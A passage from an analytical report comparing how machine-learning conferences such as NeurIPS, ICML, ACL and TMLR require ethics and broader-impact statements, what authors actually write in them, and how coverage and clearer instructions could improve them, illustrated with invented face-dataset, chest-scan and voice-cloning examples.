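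| ACM FAccT 2027 | Optional | 1 extra page, shared with other closing statements | Both | Reviewers and chairs, then the public | Desk rejection for violating ACM's code |
| AAAI 2027 | Optional | Inside the 7 pages | Not specified | Reviewers, then the public | Rejection for violating the ethics policy |
| TMLR | Required if there is a significant risk of harm | No fixed limit | Consequences | Reviewers and editors, then the public | Withdrawal or retraction of unethical research |
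| NIME | Expected if there are concerns | Not specified | Both, plus funding and conflicts of interest | Conference chairs and reviewers | No automatic rejection; retraction and a ban for plagiarism |

### Which consequences count

In the NeurIPS checklist, authors report whether their paper discusses both the good and bad effects it might have on society. NeurIPS suggests considering three situations: the technology works as intended, it is used as intended but gives wrong results, or somebody misuses it. Authors should point out a harmful application if there is a direct path to it. For example, a paper on a better image generator could reasonably mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks does not have to mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. The optimisation proof from the previous section would be exempt for the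 same reason.

ICML's *Research Ethics* has a similar exemption. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, application or data, and explain their decisions. But they do not have to comprehensively address risks outside the reasonable scope of a paper, particularly those that come from people applying general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways".

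These exemptions suit theoretical work but are much less useful to someone releasing a language model. Language models are very general-purpose, but people already know many ways to misuse them, so the risks are hardly speculative. NeurIPS lists pre-trained language models among the releases with a high risk of misuse and asks whether the paper describes safeguards for them.

The language-processing conferences ask about a wider range of harms. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to any application, positive or negative. It also asks them to consider whether their research gives some languages too much attention at the expense of others, a harm that neither ICML nor NeurIPS mentions. Most published language research could probably address this, even if it has no obvious malicious use.

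The fullest account of what might go wrong is in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which has eight areas of particular concern for society:

- Safety. Authors should consider whether someone could foreseeably use the technology to injure or kill people, including through side effects or misuse.
- Security. If an application could open security holes or cause serious accidents, authors should recommend or build protections.
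- Discrimination. The technology might exclude people or treat them worse, for instance when they need healthcare, education or credit.
- Surveillance. Researchers should check local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and nobody should use surveillance to predict race, sexuality or other protected characteristics.
- Deception and harassment. Authors should disclose whether their approach could help people commit fraud, impersonate public figures or spread hate speech.
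- Environment. Research might promote fossil fuel extraction, increase consumption or produce a lot of greenhouse gas.
- Human rights. NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity, and strongly discourages work that could deny people rights such as privacy and free speech.
- Bias and fairness. Authors should inspect models and datasets for bias against people of a particular gender, race or sexuality.

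In most of these areas, NeurIPS only asks authors to consider the problem or tell readers about it. It refuses weapons research that aims to increase lethality, and it is also much stricter about illegal activity. The rule on illegal activity could be awkward for researchers who study censorship, since a government that blocks websites may well have outlawed measuring the blocking. The code partly addresses this elsewhere. Researchers who could not comply with a law because of human rights violations, such as restrictions on free expression, must provide additional information.

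ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS code but sorts concerns differently. ICML reviewers can flag a paper under six headings:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate applications, including threats to human rights
- responsible research practice, such as IRB approval and participants' consent
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity, which covers plagiarism and fraud and goes straight to the programme chairs

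There is no heading for environmental damage. ICML asks for a thoughtful discussion of the risks in papers about weapons. It does not repeat the refusal in the NeurIPS code, but it refers authors to that code for more detail.

ICLR's own code sets out broader principles. Researchers should give more weight to less advantaged people when the interests of different groups conflict, and go beyond the legal minimum when using data. ICLR also warns that well-intended actions may lead to harm, which is close to the argument Olteanu and colleagues make about responsible AI research. The code was originally due for review every year, but the last review it records was in August 2020.

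Venues also differ over remedies. At TMLR, a required statement must discuss both the harm and possible ways to reduce it. ICML strongly encourages authors to propose such measures when feasible, while NeurIPS says only that they "could also discuss" them. Olteanu and colleagues feared that authors expected to offer remedies would discuss only harms they can fix. If so, the problem should be worst at TMLR. But TMLR requires a statement only when the work is risky, and readers of such work have the most use for a remedy.

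### Data and copyright

ICML calls the fair use of copyrighted material for training generative models controversial, and tells authors whose datasets contain such material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement, which is otherwise mostly about future effects. This applies to many papers, because anyone who trains a language model on ordinary web pages is almost certainly using copyrighted text. These authors cannot honestly use the ready-made sentence alone. They could easily miss the instruction, however, because it appears on the research ethics page rather than in the part of the call that describes the impact statement.

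NeurIPS also acknowledges that copyright norms are still evolving, and insists only that authors respect a dataset's licence if it has one. ACL Rolling Review goes further and asks researchers who use data without consent to justify the legal basis in the paper, for instance by arguing that the research is in the public interest under EU data protection law. It also reminds authors that some websites forbid people to infer users' health or sexual orientation from their data. Anyone writing the invented paper on depression would need to check this before anything else.

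NeurIPS expects researchers who create datasets about real people to ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. The second option is important in practice because researchers cannot easily contact two million people whose photographs are on the web. NeurIPS also tells researchers to stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise the datasets.

Some projects may be illegal regardless of what their impact statements say. ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it applies, and lists practices the Act bans, including building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The invented face dataset from the previous section looks close to this practice, so its authors would need legal advice before writing an impact statement.

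### Participants and pay

The venues' rules on research with people are more alike. ICML asks for evidence that researchers followed their institution's procedure for approval by an institutional review board (IRB) or qualified for an exemption. NeurIPS also accepts an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers, from researchers whose institutions have no formal process. This helps independent researchers and people in countries without IRBs, though review by a friendly colleague may be a weak check. ACL Rolling Review and ACM FAccT both caution that IRB approval does not settle every ethical question.

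NeurIPS asks authors who used crowdworkers whether they included the full instructions they gave the workers and details of any pay. ACL Rolling Review also asks them to discuss whether the pay was adequate, given where the workers live. NeurIPS describes its minimum pay in two different ways. In the Code of Ethics, NeurIPS sets it at the minimum hourly rate in the region where people do the work. In the checklist, NeurIPS describes the same rule as the minimum wage in "the country of the data collector". If the data collector is the researcher, a Swiss laboratory that hires workers in Kenya would owe them very different amounts under the two versions.

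Morreale and colleagues cover situations at NIME that the larger conferences do not mention. They want researchers to pay participants, particularly professional musicians who have no university salary. They normally expect explicit, informed and voluntary consent before a study begins, and when a parent has to consent for a child, the child should have a chance to consent too. Researchers should also consider how participants will feel about giving back an instrument they have learned to play when the study ends, and could let them keep it. If a study involves animals, an outside organisation has to certify their welfare.

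### Money, conflicts of interest and AI tools

Most of these venues keep funding information from reviewers, who can use a grant number to identify who wrote an anonymous paper. NeurIPS therefore asks for funding and competing interests only in the final version. Authors must list outside support from the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and computing time, and any financial relationships that others might think influenced the work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to add a brief summary of relevant conflicts and funding sources once a paper is accepted.

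TMLR collects details of funding, competing interests and IRB approval when authors submit, but does not show them to reviewers until after the decision. This protects anonymity, but if a supplier of police equipment had paid for the face dataset, reviewers would have to judge whether its authors had been candid about surveillance without knowing who the customer was. ICLR lists conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the possible topics of an ethics statement, but its authors must also stay anonymous, so they can probably mention these only in general terms.

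NIME is more demanding about disclosure. Morreale and colleagues tell authors to disclose, as early as possible, all financial support and any consultancies, shares, patents or other interests that might seem to have influenced the results.

Several venues now also ask authors about their use of AI tools. Morreale and colleagues require NIME authors to name any such tool in the ethical statement and treat undisclosed AI-generated content as plagiarism. ACM FAccT forbids authors to generate text with a language model, although they may use one to help with grammar and formatting. Every FAccT paper must include a statement on generative AI, even if the authors used none. ICLR also requires a section on AI use and includes a sample disclosure in its template.

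ICLR and FAccT let someone who submits a surveillance system leave out the ethics statement but require a statement about AI tools. These priorities are slightly odd, but the organisers can defend them. Every author can answer a question about AI tools, while many have no special ethical concern to report, and reviewers can still raise the surveillance issue themselves.

### Readers and penalties

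Venues are publishing more of what authors write. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would carry their completed checklists from that conference onward. The organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if they knew others would see their answers. NeurIPS publishes its checklists too. In 2026 ICML began publishing the original submission of each accepted paper beside the final version and the reviews, so anyone can check whether the authors expanded their impact statement after a reviewer complained.

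The most specific penalties are for careless checklists. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) may desk-reject a paper if its authors tick "yes" for every question, including those that do not apply, or fail to say where in the paper the information appears. Both ARR and NeurIPS accept an honest "no" with a reason. On the NeurIPS question about its Code of Ethics, "N/A" means that the authors have not read the code.

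The consequences of a thin statement are less clear. ICML gives no separate penalty for a poor impact statement. ACL Rolling Review reserves the right to reject papers whose authors have "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns", which could cover a bad statement as well as bad research. On the NeurIPS scoring scale, a paper that receives a clear "accept" should have no unaddressed ethical considerations. So NeurIPS does not require a broader impact section, but authors may lose marks for saying nothing. For the most serious violations of its code, NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication and inform the authors' institutions.

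TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow the editors-in-chief to withdraw or retract unethical research. Morreale and colleagues write that falling short of NIME's code will not lead to automatic rejection, but they expect authors to show that they have tried to deal with the problem.

### One paper at six venues

Suppose the creators of a face dataset write a frank page explaining that they did not ask the people in the photographs for consent, that few of those people are over 70, and that anyone can ask them to delete a picture. Even if the project is legal, they could not submit the same page to every venue.

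At ICML, the page can serve as the impact statement without taking space from the experiments. The authors would have to add a paragraph on copyright, though, because the photographs are copyrighted and the page does not mention this.

At NeurIPS, the page would take up a ninth of the main text. The authors would probably cut it to a paragraph and move the details into an appendix and the checklist. There they would also have to describe the release's safeguards and explain how they avoided including unsafe images. They might not have considered either when writing the original page.

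ICLR would accept the one-page ethics statement at its present length but wouldn't require it. AAAI wouldn't require it either, and there it would take up a seventh of the paper. An author with one more experiment to report would be strongly tempted to drop it.

For ACM FAccT, the authors would need to write more about their own conduct. The conference asks what ethical challenges they faced during the research and how they addressed them, so they could not write "we did not ask for consent" without explaining why. They also could not have a chatbot write the statement.

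TMLR would require a statement for a searchable collection of named faces, because it clearly carries a significant risk of harm. The statement would have to describe the benefits and dangers, and discuss what might reduce the dangers. The offer to delete pictures is a start, but it does little for people who never learn that they are in the collection.

The optimisation proof would need only the ready-made sentence at ICML and nothing at ICLR, AAAI or TMLR. The NeurIPS checklist might be harder, because answering "N/A" to the question about broader impacts means that the work has no impact on society, and faster training presumably has some. A scrupulous author could instead answer "no" and explain that the paper does not discuss societal impact because the result has no direct path to a harmful application.

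## Why no statement covers every ethical principle

The ethics statement for the face dataset is a frank page about consent, age and requests for deletion. It doesn't mention the electricity it takes to train a system on two million photographs, the security guards who might lose work to face-recognition cameras, or the governments that might buy those cameras. A second page would have helped, but an ethicist could easily find enough concerns to fill ten. A statement's coverage is the share of relevant concerns it discusses. A statement of a few hundred words can get close to 100% coverage only by saying almost nothing about each concern.

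### Many principles, loosely defined

Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many lists of ethical principles for AI, most of them after 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 of these documents and found eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Fewer than half of the documents mentioned beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, or trust. Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. American and British organisations had issued 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. A more representative collection might have produced a different list.

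Organisations that named the same principle often meant different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found that "transparency" could mean publishing source code, explaining how a system uses data, admitting its limitations or disclosing who had invested in it. Some organisations held developers responsible for what AI does, and others named designers, institutions or the whole industry. None defined dignity beyond specifying that humans have it and robots don't. An author who addressed transparency only by linking to code would therefore satisfy some guidelines but not others.

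Even documents written to classify the risks of AI leave out a good deal. *The AI risk repository* (2024) compares published documents on AI risk against a list of seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The average document covered 67% of the domains, and one covered only two. Researchers writing an ethics statement have to fit it in at the end of a paper about something else.

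### Principles in conflict

Authors sometimes cannot follow one principle without giving up part of another. Jobin and colleagues give the example that developers are told to reduce bias by gathering ever larger and more varied datasets, but respect for privacy means giving people more control over their data, and some will withhold it. The same conflict can arise when researchers only want to check for bias. If a hospital deletes patients' ethnicity from its records before sharing their scans, the patients become harder to identify, but the researchers can no longer find out whether their model misses more tumours in one ethnic group than in another.

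Openness can conflict with preventing misuse. Researchers normally publish their models and code so that others can check the results, but *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023) describes two influential papers whose authors withheld theirs for fear of misuse. This made impersonation harder, but presumably also made it harder to test the findings or build a detector for fake audio.

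The guidelines also conflict over how much harm is acceptable. Some require developers to avoid harm whatever the benefits, while others ask them to weigh risks against benefits. A cancer-screening model that finds more tumours but also leads to biopsies for some healthy people could meet the second requirement but not the first.

In all of these cases, authors could fully cover both principles by mentioning them in one sentence. Readers would learn much more if they knew which principle the authors put first and what they gave up for it, but that takes longer to explain. The guidelines are little help, because Jobin and colleagues found them unclear about which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

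### Twenty-one words each

The average NeurIPS statement in 2020 was 169 words long. Divided evenly, that would allow about 21 words for each of the eight areas of concern in the current NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which came later. It would allow about 15 words for each of the eleven principles from the 2019 review, and about three for each of the 50 ethical considerations in the template from *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2022).

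The developers of a tumour-detection model might write this 21-word sentence: "We trained the model on scans from two hospitals, so it may miss tumours in patients whom those hospitals rarely treat." It identifies a danger and the people who face it, but has no room for how many tumours the model misses, whether the developers checked, or what another hospital should do. A full page, the most that ICLR allows, holds perhaps 600 words, or 75 for each of the eight areas. That would be enough for a short explanation of each, though few papers need all eight.

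### What authors write about

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read NeurIPS 2020 statements in random order. Nanayakkara grouped passages into themes while reading, rather than starting with a fixed list of topics, and all three researchers met regularly to discuss the groups. They stopped after 300 of the 1,899 papers, when new statements were adding little, and then counted how often selected themes appeared.

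Bias, including unfairness, appeared in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and labour and the media (mostly misinformation and deepfakes) in 6% each. In a random sample of this size, the figure for bias could be off by about five percentage points either way, which might reorder the top three but would not bring labour close to them.

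Efficiency was more common than any of these, at 30%. Authors often presented it as a benefit without explaining who would gain. Many also praised their method's accuracy or its ability to work on new problems. Machine-learning researchers value these qualities anyway, and an author could copy most of such a passage from the paper's introduction.

The percentages cover benefits as well as harms, so they overstate how often authors warned readers. Some authors who mentioned the environment expected their faster method to save energy, and some who mentioned privacy had designed a method that keeps data on people's own devices. "Bias" can also mean either discrimination or statistical error. In one paper on removing noise from images, the authors warned that a failure could cause "biases or failures" in later tasks, and Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell which kind of bias this was. The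 share of authors who warned about discrimination must be below 24%, but the study does not show by how much.

Statements also varied greatly in how specific they were. In a genetics paper, the authors explained that most of the studies behind their risk scores had used people of European ancestry, so the scores were less accurate for everyone else and could widen existing gaps in health. Other authors only named a field, such as psychophysics, where someone might apply their work. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though some named only an area such as healthcare. Only 10% indicated when the effects might occur, and these were rarely more specific than "immediate" or "long-term".

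When authors expressed uncertainty, it was mostly about their own methods, such as cautions that a guarantee held only under certain assumptions or that an approximation might fail without warning. An engineer who plans to use the method needs to know this, but a lay reader would struggle to work out from these cautions who might get hurt.

Benotti and Blackburn classified the 90 optional ethics sections from ACL 2021 by whether each discussed benefits, harms and vulnerable groups, roughly the subjects that ACL's guidance had raised. Their classification helps show what authors use the section for, but it does not distinguish one harm from another. A warning that "users may be affected" and a careful account of how a captioning system fails deaf children would both count as discussing harm.

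Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, recorded the specific concerns raised in ethics statements. They extracted 480 statements from language-processing papers published in 2022 and 1,100 from 2023. Two annotators labelled each concern, staying as close as possible to the original wording, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

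The 1,580 statements yielded only 1,317 labels, fewer than one each, but those labels included 166 different concerns. So the field as a whole thought of many ethical problems, but a typical author mentioned at most one. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and environmental impact, and more than a third of the papers raised none. Among the 2023 statements, 67% contained a disclaimer, such as a sentence saying that the authors had followed ACL's code or paid their annotators fairly. Only 40% listed concerns, 37% described steps the authors had taken, and 27% gave advice to others.

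### What they leave out

None of these studies measured coverage, which would require deciding which concerns were relevant to each paper and then checking which of them the authors discussed. If only 6% of NeurIPS papers had any foreseeable effect on jobs, 6% would be the right share of statements to mention labour. Researchers can still compare what authors wrote with what other people worry about.

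The table compares the 84 guidelines with the 300 NeurIPS statements, though their categories match only loosely. In the guidelines, for example, solidarity mostly meant protecting people from AI's effects on employment, but some public bodies discussed jobs under justice instead.

| Principle in the guidelines and nearest theme in the statements | Guidelines up to 2019 | NeurIPS statements, 2020 |
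|---|---|---|
| Transparency; interpretability | 87% | 10% |
| Justice and fairness; bias | 81% | 24% |
| Privacy; privacy | 56% | 19% |
| Sustainability; environment | 17% | 10% |
| Solidarity; labour | 7% | 6% |

Every figure is lower for the statements than for the guidelines, which is expected because the writer of a general guideline has more room and no particular paper to discuss. Jobs and the environment, in the bottom two rows, were rare in the guidelines too, so an author who consulted a few guidelines for ideas might easily have missed both.

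Karamolegkou and colleagues recruited 200 people online and asked them to write down their ethical concerns about language technology. About a quarter of the non-professionals mentioned unemployment, compared with 10 of the 1,580 ethics statements, or 0.6% (the paper gives 0.006%, apparently by mistake). The public also worried about isolation, over-dependence on AI, the loss of creativity and critical thinking, and AI that people can no longer control. Most of these concerns were missing from the statements.

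The comparison is a little unfair to the authors, because the survey covered a whole technology and each author was writing about a single paper. One slightly better method of analysing grammar will not put a translator out of work, though a thousand such improvements might. Energy use and people's growing dependence on machines also build up over thousands of papers. No single author causes this kind of harm, which is probably a large part of why authors leave it out.

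Authors may be more likely to address a concern if guidance raises it. ACL's 2021 guidance raised energy use, and environmental impact was among the six most common concerns in ethics statements in language-processing papers over the next two years. The NeurIPS checklist's examples of negative impact, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), include disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security, but not jobs or the environment. The 2020 statements were written without this list, so it cannot explain what they left out, but it gives today's authors little reason to do better.

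More recently, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, reviewed 153 papers involving large language models from the 2020 to 2024 meetings of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They recorded the limitations and risks that authors acknowledged anywhere in a paper, not just in an ethics section. Authors often questioned whether their results were valid and reproducible. Like efficiency at NeurIPS, these concerns are mainly about the quality of the research.

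### Mention everything, or choose

To improve coverage, a venue could expect authors to mention every principle on a list. Alternatively, it could ask them to discuss only the concerns that matter most for their paper.

The strongest reason to prefer the list is that readers cannot interpret an omission. If a statement doesn't mention jobs, they cannot tell whether the authors considered the issue and dismissed it or never thought of it. A list makes authors think about jobs at least briefly, even if they otherwise wouldn't have. It also lets readers compare papers line by line. With a list, authors who have something to hide must either admit it or write an evasive sentence that a reviewer can challenge.

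If a statement gave every principle its own line, most of the lines would be empty for most papers, and readers would soon stop looking for the ones that weren't. A serious danger would also get the same space as a trivial one. Authors can also cover a whole list without telling readers anything. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* answers yes to the NeurIPS checklist's question about the Code of Ethics because "we fully adhere to the stated ethical principles". This answer is acceptable, but it covers all eight areas of the code without giving details about any of them.

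Authors who choose which concerns to discuss can raise one that no standard list includes. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a largely theoretical paper, gives mathematical bounds on how well a type of neural network can reason. In its checklist, the paper warns that someone might cite these bounds to certify a system as reliable for important decisions instead of testing it on the actual task. It addresses general misuse in one more sentence and explains why it contributes to such misuse only indirectly. An author working through the eight NeurIPS areas would be unlikely to think of the first warning, because it comes from thinking about this particular result. The warning also suggests that theorists sometimes have more to write about than the exemptions for theoretical work imply.

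Authors who can choose may pick harmless topics, either to protect their chances of acceptance or because those are the topics they understand. Even if every author were honest, thousands of researchers could each reasonably decide that jobs were not among the top two concerns for their own paper, and the field would then publish almost nothing about jobs.

Authors could reduce these problems by using a list to think through the issues and then choosing which to write about. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) presents a template for this. Researchers consider possible economic, political, environmental and cultural effects, as well as effects on knowledge. They then assess each risk by how likely, large and concentrated the harm would be and how soon it might happen, and record which risks they rank high and which low. If they published the ranking in an appendix, readers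 could check which risks they had chosen not to discuss.

Authors can also name what they left out. *MLE Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that carry out engineering work on recommendation systems, answers "No" to the NeurIPS checklist's question about broader impacts. It explains that it does not concretely discuss risks such as badly specified rewards, unsafe changes to models, greater use of computing power and unequal effects on users. Discussing at least one of these would have been better, but a reviewer who reads this one-sentence admission knows exactly what to ask about.

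A third possibility is for someone else to write the complete account. Mohammad proposes "ethics sheets", each of which covers a whole task, such as recognising emotions. He compares them to survey articles because a few good ones could serve many researchers. An author could cite the sheet for the general concerns and use the 169 words for what is new in the paper. This seems especially promising for harms that build up over many papers, as long as somebody keeps the sheets up to date.

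Under any of these arrangements, authors can discuss a concern without acting on it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined 446 papers resubmitted after reviewers had flagged an ethical problem, and found that in 83% of them the authors had not changed the methods or procedures in question.

### A model that reads chest scans

Suppose the tumour-detection model looks for lung cancer in chest scans. Its developers trained it on 80,000 scans from two city hospitals, which removed patients' names and ethnicity first. The model misses 8% of tumours overall, but 19% on scans from machines more than ten years old, which many rural hospitals still use. If the developers had to mention all eight areas in the NeurIPS code, they might write this:

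| Area | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Safety | "The model misses 8% of tumours, so a doctor should always check the scan." |
| Security | "Someone with access to a hospital's network could alter scans to mislead the model." |
| Discrimination | "Patients at hospitals with older machines may receive worse care." |
| Surveillance | "The model has no use in surveillance." |
| Deception and harassment | "The model cannot generate text or images." |
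| Environment | "Training used about as much electricity as a household uses in two months." |
| Human rights | "We know of no way in which the model would restrict anyone's rights." |
| Bias and fairness | "We could not compare error rates between ethnic groups." |

This statement is 87 words long, so a statement of average length can cover every principle. The sentence about security is useful, because developers who were free to choose what to cover might not have thought of it. But three of the eight sentences contain no useful information, and the most important number is missing. A rural hospital would learn that its patients "may receive worse care", but not that the model would miss almost one tumour in five.

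If the developers chose only the concerns that mattered most, they might write this instead:

> The model misses 8% of tumours overall but 19% of those on scans from machines over ten years old, which are common in rural hospitals. A hospital with such machines should test the model on its own scans before relying on it. The hospitals removed patients' ethnicity from the records to protect privacy, so we could not check whether the model works equally well for every group. A hospital that holds this information should check this before using the model on patients.

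The selective version is five words shorter and much more useful to a hospital. It also explains how the conflict between privacy and checking for bias turned out, and who can still address it.

Suppose the developers would rather not draw attention to the older machines. If they could choose their topics, they could write 80 honest words about electricity and the removal of patients' names, and a reviewer might never notice the omission. With the list, they would have to write something under safety and discrimination. They could still evade the issue by writing, truthfully, that the model "performed well at both hospitals", but a suspicious reviewer would at least have a sentence to question.

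Neither version mentions the radiologists, who may lose work to the model or lose some of their skill by relying on it. The selective authors did not think of them, and the authors who used the list had no reason to, because none of the eight areas is about jobs. A statement that covers every area on a list can still omit concerns that the list does not include.

Medical researchers do not always put their ethical work under an ethics heading, either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023) reviews 193 articles, 162 of which reported original research. Only nine of those had an ethical motive or a dedicated discussion of ethics, but another 66 articles in the review investigated ethical matters through measurements or technical methods. A study of ethics statements would miss a team's year of work on making scans harder to trace back to patients, even though that work does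 more for privacy than a paragraph about it would.

For the chest-scan model, the selective statement is better for hospitals, and the list is better for a reviewer who doubts the developers' candour. A venue could get most of both benefits by adding jobs to the list, making the list part of its checklist, and leaving authors free to write at length about one or two concerns. NeurIPS already has a checklist, but a single question covers nearly all harm to society.

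## How clear the instructions are, and how to write a useful statement

NeurIPS authors in 2020 had to piece together the rules for the new broader impact section from several documents. The call for papers had only two sentences about it, with a request to cover both good and bad outcomes. The document template contained four prompts, and a web page answering authors' questions had some further advice.

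### The 2020 instructions

The organisers suggested in the template that authors discuss who might benefit from the research or be disadvantaged by it, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method relied on biases in the data. These questions are reasonable, but authors could not tell from them how far ahead to look, how likely a harm had to be before they should mention it, or whether one sentence on each question was enough.

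The organisers also worded the opt-out in two ways. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the template allowed any authors who believed the section did not apply to them to write that. The NeurIPS web page offered this option for very theoretical or general work. Generality is a poor test of whether the section applies, because general techniques often have the most uses.

NeurIPS linked to the ethics statement in a 2019 paper by Gillick and Bamman, *Breaking Speech Recognizers to Imagine Lyrics*, as a model. That statement is 191 words long. Authors who did not opt out in 2020 wrote 184 words on average. The similar length may be a coincidence, but they had little else to imitate. Because the example was about song lyrics, a theorist could not have learned much from it.

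Authors also had trouble working out what reviewers would do with the section. Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, compared reading the official messages to doing a puzzle. NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but it could reject one on ethical grounds. A candid statement could therefore lead a reviewer to flag a problem they would otherwise have missed, and the ethics reviewers could then reject the paper. NeurIPS could still accurately say that the statement was not the sole reason. Hullman concluded that authors who knew of a problem their reviewers might miss would be slightly safer not disclosing it.

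The section was also not strictly required at submission. According to figures from the programme chairs that Hullman quotes, about 9% of submissions lacked one, and NeurIPS rejected none of them for that reason. Only accepted papers had to add it. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The survey found confusion about how reviewers would assess the statements, and respondents would have liked examples.

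### Five readings of one requirement

Suppose researchers use podcasts and videos they scraped from the web to train a model that can copy a person's voice from ten seconds of speech. This example is invented, but Ashurst and colleagues found real authors who interpreted the 2020 requirement in each of the ways below.

| What some authors discussed | What the voice researchers might write | What a reader would not learn |
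|---|---|---|
| Only benefits to society | "Patients who are losing their speech could keep a version of their own voice." | A caller could pretend to be somebody else. |
| Only effects on the technical field | "Our method will help researchers build speech models with less data." | People outside the field may notice too. |
| Only new harms | "Voice cloning already exists, so our work creates no new risk." | Earlier models needed ten minutes of speech. |
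| Only near-term effects | "We know of no product that will use the model within six months." | A company might release one in the seventh. |
| Reproducibility | "We publish our code and all our settings." | The speakers never agreed to take part. |

All five statements could be true, and the official wording clearly ruled out only the one about benefits. But a regulator who collected them could not compare them. If one paper mentions fraud and another does not, the difference may come from how the authors read the instructions rather than from the technology.

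The authors who discussed only new harms had a reasonable point, because a harm that would happen anyway is not really a consequence of their paper. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a group who argued that their method improved existing capabilities without introducing "a radical new capability", and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. But small improvements can matter a great deal. If cloning a voice takes ten seconds of clear speech instead of ten minutes, many more people can be imitated from recordings that are already online. Authors who use this argument should explain what people could already do and how much easier the new method makes it.

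Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors mentioned mostly benefits because they confused the requirement with similar ones from research funders. The US National Science Foundation has its own "broader impacts" criterion, for which it invites applicants to list benefits. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one author at an American institution, so many authors had probably written such a section before.

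This explanation is plausible, but Ashurst and colleagues studied the finished statements and did not ask the authors about their thinking. Authors who understood the requirement also had reasons to dwell on the benefits, so clearer instructions would help only those who were confused. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers are used to promoting their work, and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down its risks.

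### Vague instructions and detailed ones

Prunkl and colleagues warn that giving authors more detailed guidance has a drawback. Authors write poor statements when the guidance is too thin, but they may simply repeat it in their statements when it is too prescriptive.

Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors closely followed even the four short prompts of 2020, and the prompts' wording appears in statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote. In one paper, the authors wrote that they "do not leverage biases in the data". In another, they wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research", and few people would choose the words "put at disadvantage" without the prompt.

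Authors have treated later instructions in the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on how similar different language models' answers are, states in its NeurIPS checklist that its research "conform, in every respect, with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics". The missing "s" probably comes from the checklist question, which begins "Does the research". The paper discusses broader impacts separately in an appendix. At the music conference NIME, many authors write a single paragraph that follows the wording of the guidelines.

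*Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that create their own tools, is an extreme case. Instead of an impact statement, it has ICML's instructions for writing one, which begin "Authors are required to include a statement" and include advice to think about whether the paper needs further discussion. Somebody presumably forgot to replace the template text.

Venues can partly escape the dilemma by asking for facts. Authors have to think to answer "How many of the people in your dataset agreed to be in it?", whereas they can answer "Who might be put at a disadvantage?" with "nobody" without thinking. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), a paper on whether language models can tell impossible events from improbable ones, has a short ethics section. It first states that the authors do not believe the study raises any ethical concerns, which gives a reader little to examine. But it also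 reports that all the experiments took less than two hours of computing on one type of processor, which anyone with the same hardware could check.

Factual questions work best for things that have already happened, such as how researchers gathered data or what they paid people. Authors can't look up how many frauds a voice model will make possible, so for predictions they probably need good examples more than precise questions. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends that conferences show authors several excellent statements from previous years. Authors could copy those too, but a statement full of details about somebody else's dataset is harder to reuse than a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

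Barnett and colleagues also suggest that conferences collect the statement with the abstract, a week before the full paper is due. Authors would then have to write it before the final rush, but a week is still too short to run a new experiment or collect the data differently.

### The two guides from 2020

For more detail, NeurIPS referred authors to two blog posts by outsiders. Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues described their *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* as unofficial. They hoped that writing the statements would, over time, teach machine-learning researchers more about governing technology and help them build connections with policymakers. Five of the guide's seven authors also worked on the paper in which Prunkl and colleagues warned that the requirement might well fail.

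Nanayakkara and colleagues describe three parts of this guide. Authors get a set of questions to think about, an "Impact Stack" for working through the layers of a technology's impact in order, and several example statements. The stack is useful for authors who would otherwise stop at the technical result. For the voice model, the layers might look like this:

1. The method copies a voice from ten seconds of speech instead of ten minutes.
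2. A developer can build it into a phone app, because users no longer have to record a long sample.
3. Someone with no technical skill can take a stranger's voice from a short video.
4. Banks and relatives can no longer rely on recognising a caller's voice.

An author who stopped after the first step would have written a sentence about efficiency. The people who could get hurt appear only in the third and fourth steps. Each step is a claim readers can dispute. For example, a bank might reply that it stopped relying on voices years ago.

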